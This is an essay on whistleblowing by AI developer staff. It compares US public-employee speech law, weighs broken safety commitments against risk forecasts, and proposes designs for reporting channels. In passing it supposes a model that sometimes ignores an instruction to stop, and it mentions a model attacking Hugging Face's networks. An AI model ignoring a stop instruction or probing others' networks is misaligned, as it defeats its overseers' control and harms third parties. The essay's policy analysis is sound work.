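The American constitution gives public employees some freedom to criticise their employer. After voters in an Illinois school district rejected a tax increase in September 1964, a teacher named Marvin Pickering wrote to a local newspaper criticising how the school board divided money between teaching and athletics. The board dismissed him. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the board had violated his right to free speech. His letter had not disrupted his teaching or the schools, and the court thought teachers were the people most likely to have informed opinions about school spending. Some of his figures were wrong, but nobody had proved that he lied or was reckless. Courts now weigh an employee's interest, as a citizen, in commenting on matters of public concern against the government's interest, as an employer, in running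 its services efficiently.

The court accepted that some jobs might require so much confidentiality that an employer could dismiss someone even for a true statement. It also left open whether an employer could require staff to use a narrowly drawn grievance procedure before they went to the public. Pickering's errors concerned spending figures that the board could correct from public records. If a safety researcher wrongly announced that a model had failed a test, outsiders could not check the claim and would probably assume that she knew. The court did not decide whether an employer could require someone in that position to verify her facts first, but there is a good case for allowing this.

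A later decision removed protection from much of what a safety researcher does. In 2000 Richard Ceballos, a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles County, concluded that an affidavit behind a search warrant contained serious misrepresentations. He wrote a memo recommending that his supervisors drop the case. They went ahead with it, and he said they then reassigned him, moved him to another courthouse and denied him a promotion. In *Garcetti et al. v. Ceballos* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4. The majority held that public employees do not speak as citizens when they make statements as part of their official duties, so the Constitution does not protect them from discipline for those statements.

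Ceballos might have had more protection if he had written to a newspaper. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought it "perverse" to give employees a reason to voice their concerns publicly before talking frankly to their superiors. He cited several cases, including one of an engineer who lost a job after warning supervisors that a dam might be structurally unstable. The majority replied that an employer who dislikes the incentive to go public can invite criticism through an internal forum, and that whistleblower statutes already protect people who expose wrongdoing.

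None of this constitutional law binds a private company. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that on 11 September 2026, about three weeks before OpenAI dismissed him, Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. A company can withdraw that permission. If OpenAI were a government agency, a court might treat his post like Pickering's letter. A constitutional claim over his conversations with METR would be weaker, because he defends them as part of his job, which would count against him under *Garcetti*.

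AI staff have no constitutional right to disclose, which makes disclosure more dangerous for them but does little to make it wrong. Boot defends whistleblowers, even in government, because of the public importance of what they disclose, not because of their freedom of expression. On that view, the engineer and a civil servant with the same evidence have equally good reasons to speak. Legislatures can replace the missing right with statutes, as the *Garcetti* majority expected. But Bommasani and colleagues note that existing whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public employees, so private staff have neither the constitutional right nor an equivalent statute.

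A company therefore has to promise in its contracts the protection that the Constitution does not give its staff. The contracts should also cover reports that employees make as part of their job, which *Garcetti* left unprotected. A tester who writes in her regular report that a model is dangerous should have the same protection as a colleague who files a complaint through the hotline. SB 53's danger provision has the opposite gap, since it protects only staff whose work includes assessing risk.

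### Forecasts and broken promises

Snowden exposed a programme that was already running, and Boisjoly testified about a crew who had already died. AI staff often have a less certain harm to report. Mikita Balesni wrote publicly in September 2026 that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, but other well-informed researchers would put the figure far lower. Training a more capable model is usually lawful, and the feared harm has no identifiable victims yet.

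This makes disclosure harder to justify. An official who reveals that the legislature never voted for a war is reporting a fact, whereas a researcher who publishes confidential documents to support a forecast is acting on an estimate that her colleagues may reasonably reject. The researcher could reply that exposing people to a serious risk without their consent wrongs them even if no accident follows, as a drunk driver wrongs other people on the road even if he gets home safely. But hardly anyone disputes that drunk driving is dangerous. When people disagree about how large a risk is, the researcher still has to show that it is serious.

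When an engineer has no other wrong to report, a broken public commitment can often serve as one. If a company promises to test a model before using it, legislators may decide not to require the tests, customers may buy the product and researchers may join the company. If the company then secretly skips the tests, it deceives everyone who relied on the promise. The engineer can prove this with the published promise and the test log, without forecasting anything. The company cannot complain that she has imposed her own standard of safety, because she is applying the one it chose.

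Some commitments are too vague or too trivial to serve this purpose. A company that says it plans to run tests can still change its plans, unlike one that says it will not use the model until it has run them. The commitment must also matter to safety. Anthropic broke one when it finished its evaluations three days late, but the delay alone would not have justified giving confidential papers to a newspaper. A company may also openly drop a test it finds useless. Under SB 53, large developers must report major changes to their safety frameworks within 30 days, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. An employee can criticise such a change, but once the company has announced it, she has no broken promise to expose.

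Relying on commitments also favors companies that make none, since a developer with no testing policy cannot break one, so commitments need legal backing. SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to breach its published framework, but a federal law like the one in Anthropic's draft could remove that prohibition.

Even if a company has promised nothing, its staff may be able to show that it describes a danger differently in private and in public. Large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their catastrophic risk assessments every three months. If a company's risk team puts the chance of a serious accident at 10% but the company calls it negligible in the summary, an employee can report the discrepancy without showing that 10% is right.

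The channel should handle forecasts and broken promises differently. An investigator can find out whether a test took place, but cannot confirm or refute a prediction when it is made. OpenAI's practice of asking whether the right people made a decision with sufficient information works fairly well for forecasts but badly for broken promises. For forecasts, the company could record the estimate, the evidence and the date, require the decision-makers to reply in writing, and later compare the estimate with what happened. If a researcher's warnings kept coming true, managers would find it harder to dismiss her as alarmist.

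### Commercial secrets and hazardous ones

A state can argue that keeping its military plans secret protects its citizens, whereas a company mostly keeps its plans secret to protect its income. That aim is legitimate, but it is a weaker reason to keep the public from learning about a danger. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which predates today's frontier models, Katyal (2019) recommends whistleblowing as a counterweight to trade secrecy. She objects that courts often refuse to let defendants see the code of software that produced the evidence against them. Her examples of whistleblowers include Christopher Wylie, who risked liability under his confidentiality agreements to explain how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had exploited about 50 million Facebook profiles. His account, which people could understand without a copy of the firm's software,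 prompted several federal inquiries.

Other secrets could hurt people if they got out. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's supervision. Instructions for getting past a model's safeguards, or for using it to make a pathogen, are more directly dangerous. A company cannot recall copied weights the way a state can change codes that have become public. Publishing such material is harder to justify than publishing most state secrets, and it is difficult to imagine a case where publishing the weights would be the only way to warn people.

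The threat of theft is real. The Free Press Journal mentions the 2026 arrest of a Saudi national who had allegedly bugged OpenAI's meeting rooms. But hazard is also a convenient excuse for secrecy, because a company that calls a secret dangerous to reveal usually has a commercial reason to keep it as well. Governments overclassify documents too, but they at least have official rules and overseers for classification. At a company, the managers whom a disclosure would embarrass may also decide whether it is hazardous.

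Asking what a reader could do with the information is safer than relying on what the company calls it. Bommasani and colleagues draw several useful distinctions. Publishing something that competitors already know does the developer little harm. General descriptions of a risk can usually be public, especially if researchers have shown the same risk in other models. Details of a particular vulnerability should go first to the people who can fix it, and sensitive commercial information can go to a government that stores it securely. Under these distinctions, the engineer could tell anyone that the tests did not take place, but should show only a few people what a partial test found.

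In the dispute at OpenAI, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to the dismissed researchers' letter, as reported by Scripps News. Removing details protects a company's secrets if the details are what rivals need. It offers less protection if the valuable secret is that a technique works at all, because a rival who knows this can invest in the technique with more confidence. Someone who warns that a powerful new design hides a model's reasoning may also be telling competitors that the design is worth copying. That risk is a good reason to take such a warning to a regulator or an authorised evaluator before the public, but not a good reason to keep quiet.

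A channel can make this easier by dividing each report in two. The main part would describe the problem in terms that any director or regulator could read. A separate annex, opened only by people with the right expertise and secure equipment, would hold whatever could help an attacker. Someone outside the management line, such as an outside expert appointed by the board, should be able to overrule a manager who calls the main part hazardous. The reporter should also be able to say where the evidence is instead of copying it, so that proving her case does not create a new security risk.

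### People at risk in other countries

The whistleblower Kumar and Santoro describe appeals to citizens, who can vote their government out. An untested model could harm people all over the world, most of whom cannot vote for anyone who regulates its developer. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so if a model is used everywhere, a channel that leads only to American authorities reaches officials who answer to about that share of the people at risk.

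The democratic-authority objection becomes even weaker because a decision by Congress to accept a danger would not express the will of people in Kenya or Indonesia. Boot's idea of the public interest applies across borders fairly easily, since people everywhere need to be alive and safe to pursue a plan of life.

It is harder to say whom the engineer should tell. Suppose she works in California and reports the missing tests to the EU's AI Office because the model is on sale in Europe. The office is a public authority responsible for protecting people from the model, but some Americans would say she has given an American company's secrets to a foreign power. If she sent the same file to a rival state's intelligence service, hardly anyone would call it whistleblowing, even if that state's citizens were in just as much danger. So besides representing people at risk, the recipient must have a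 lawful role in dealing with the danger and a reason to keep the technical details safe.

In states, too, the people at risk are not always voters. The surveillance that Snowden exposed reached many foreigners who had no vote in the United States, and his disclosures mattered to them too. The difference between states and AI companies is one of degree, but it is large, because a government at least claims to act for its own citizens, while an AI company sells to customers in many countries and represents none of them.

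An international agreement could name a recipient that several governments trust, and Beri and Baker think whistleblower programmes could help to enforce such agreements. Until then, a developer can list the authorities responsible for its models in each country where people use them, and the subjects that employees may lawfully report to each. It should promise not to retaliate against an employee who reports to any of them, wherever she works. Her legal protection may not cover reports to foreign authorities, because it depends on her contract, but the company's promise can. The reporting form should also ask which countries the danger affects, since a manager in San Francisco may not think of warning a foreign regulator.

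### Few employers and large stakes

Only a handful of companies train frontier models. If one of them calls a researcher untrustworthy, the others may be reluctant to hire her, even if nobody has agreed to exclude her. She may also hold company shares worth more than her house. If the company retaliates, she could lose much of her wealth and the only kind of work she is trained for.

Losing a government job can be even worse than losing a job at an AI company. An intelligence analyst has only one government to work for in her country, and it can prosecute her as well as dismiss her. Companies compete for AI researchers, who are scarce. Wiblin thinks public criticism of AI companies works partly because the companies fear their staff will side with the critics and leave. IBTimes UK reports that dozens of Google DeepMind staff joined an internal discussion of the lifetime ban on criticism before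 Google changed its terms for new hires. Researchers who are hard to replace can therefore put pressure on a company from inside before anyone goes to the press. An hourly contractor who checks the model's answers cannot put much pressure on a company alone.

Equity affects the judgement of everyone involved. If five colleagues who each expect to make a million dollars from the next release tell the engineer that the tests do not matter, she should trust them less than five people with nothing to gain. An employee who has moved from one developer to another may instead profit from a disclosure, because she may still own shares in the first company or its rival, and a scandal at one could raise the value of the other. Under Kumar and Santoro's harm test, a person who would lose a fortune by speaking easily passes, while someone who would profit from a competitor's scandal may not. Her evidence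 could still be true, but investigators should know about the shares.

These differences mainly affect how much anyone can demand of the person who has the information, not whether the public has a claim to it. Under De George's fifth condition, a worker who risks losing most of her wealth may be permitted to speak but have no duty to. If a company wants its staff to treat reporting as part of the job, it has to reduce that risk.

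*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to require official approval for frontier AI, recommends that companies promise not to retaliate for risk-related criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit", a phrase from the 2024 open letter. The promise protects what an employee has already earned, which may be very little for a recent recruit. If an engineer has earned 1,000 of the 4,000 shares in her grant, the promise covers those 1,000, but she would still lose the other 3,000 if the company dismissed her.

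A company could close most of this gap by letting an employee's shares keep vesting while it investigates her report and for a fixed time afterwards, unless an independent reviewer finds serious misconduct. Everyone who judges the report should disclose any shares they hold in the company. Other developers could also promise not to hold a good-faith safety report against a job applicant. Each would have to make its own public promise, because an employee cannot enforce her old company's policy against a new one.

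### Is a developer's power public enough?

Some scholars would dispute much of this contrast between companies and states because they think the largest technology companies already govern. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) observes that private intermediaries set and enforce rules about speech, association and opportunity, and so exercise public authority that the public has not authorised. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers may use advanced systems internally to acquire intelligence analysis and cyberweapons like those of sovereign states, without democratic checks. If a company has a state's power, the theories written for states may apply to it.

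The comparison with whistleblowing in a democratic state applies only in part. A democratic government has both power and a mandate. Its power gives citizens a reason to watch it closely, and its mandate gives officials a reason to respect its secrets. An AI developer with great power but no mandate lacks that second reason, so its power strengthens the public's claim to know what it is doing but not its own claim to secrecy.

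The argument also depends on how much power developers have. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes power they may acquire, and users who dislike one company's model can often switch to another's. A company's power also varies with each decision. Using an untested model to write billing software hardly resembles an act of government, but letting it search for weaknesses in other people's networks comes closer, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

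American courts have been reluctant to treat private bodies as part of the state. *First Amendment Leading Case* (2019), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, lists three ways in which a private body can become bound by the Constitution: the state compels it to act, becomes entwined with it in carrying out its functions, or delegates a public function to it. The comment discusses a dispute in which two film-makers said that the private corporation running New York City's public access television channels in Manhattan had barred them because of the views in their film. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Manhattan Cmty. Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) that the corporation was a private actor. According to Justia's summary of the decision, a government licence, contract or monopoly does not make a company part of the state unless the company performs a function that traditionally only governments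 perform. Extensive regulation does not automatically make it part of the state either.

A developer with government contracts and a large share of the market would therefore probably remain private in law. The result might differ if an agency ordered the company to dismiss a researcher for her opinions, because the state would then have compelled the act. Courts could also decide that some future function of AI systems belongs only to governments. But the engineer cannot rely on either possibility when she decides whether to report the missing tests.

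A company does not gain a public mandate by imitating public institutions. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions and issues reasoned opinions much as a court would, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* treats it as the leading example of a private body that imitates a public one. If a developer built a panel like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, the panel could fairly establish whether the tests had taken place, but it could not decide on the public's behalf that the risk of skipping them was acceptable, since nobody outside the company had chosen its members or agreed to its rules.

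Disclosure has the same limit. Abiri distinguishes transparency from legitimacy and argues that people gain no say over a model's principles merely because its developer publishes them. If the engineer tells a newspaper about the tests, citizens learn what the company did, but they still need a way to act on it. Abiri proposes that citizens take part directly in drafting the principles that guide AI training. More modestly, a reporting channel could send serious unresolved disputes about public risk to a regulator instead of giving the company's own appeal panel the final word.

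### Government customers and classified work

The line between companies and states is hardest to draw when an AI company works for a government. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned from Google in 2026 over its work with the American and Israeli militaries. IBTimes UK reports that she cited a classified AI deal with the Pentagon and a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government that Google shares with Amazon. Google told the BBC that it reviews its public-sector contracts against its own policies and AI principles.

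Someone on a classified project may work for a private company, but elected governments decide what to classify, directly or through their officials. The democratic-authority objection therefore applies to her much as it would to a civil servant, because it depends on whose secret it is rather than who employs her. The theories already allow for this, since Snowden was employed by a contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, when he took the documents.

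One problem can involve both kinds of secret. Suppose the engineer discovers that the commercial version of a model sometimes ignores an instruction to stop. That is the company's secret, and the arguments about commercial secrecy apply. If she later learns that a military unit relies on the same model, the unit's use of the model may be a state secret, though the flaw does not become one. She could warn a regulator about the commercial version without mentioning the military, but a warning that soldiers are in danger would have to go to someone with clearance, even if it is more urgent.

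The law is much stricter about classified information. Boot quotes a legal text saying that, under Britain's Official Secrets Act, members of the security services may not make a general disclosure "even as a last resort". American federal employees also lose their protection from retaliation if they disclose properly classified information without authorisation. But Bommasani and colleagues point out that public-sector whistleblower protections may in some cases cover private employees when the government buys AI from their company. A government contract can therefore give an engineer a protected way to report to an inspector general while making it a crime to talk to a journalist.

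Government customers also complicate the choice of who should receive a disclosure. An agency that depends on a model may not want to hear that it is unsafe, and may help the company hide the flaw. A developer that accepts classified work needs a separate channel to someone with a security clearance who did not buy the system or approve its use. The developer should also mark which information the state has classified and forbid managers to apply that label to the company's own failings. Staff need to know the difference before they find a problem, because disclosing a state secret by mistake can send them to prison, whereas they may lose their jobs over a company secret.
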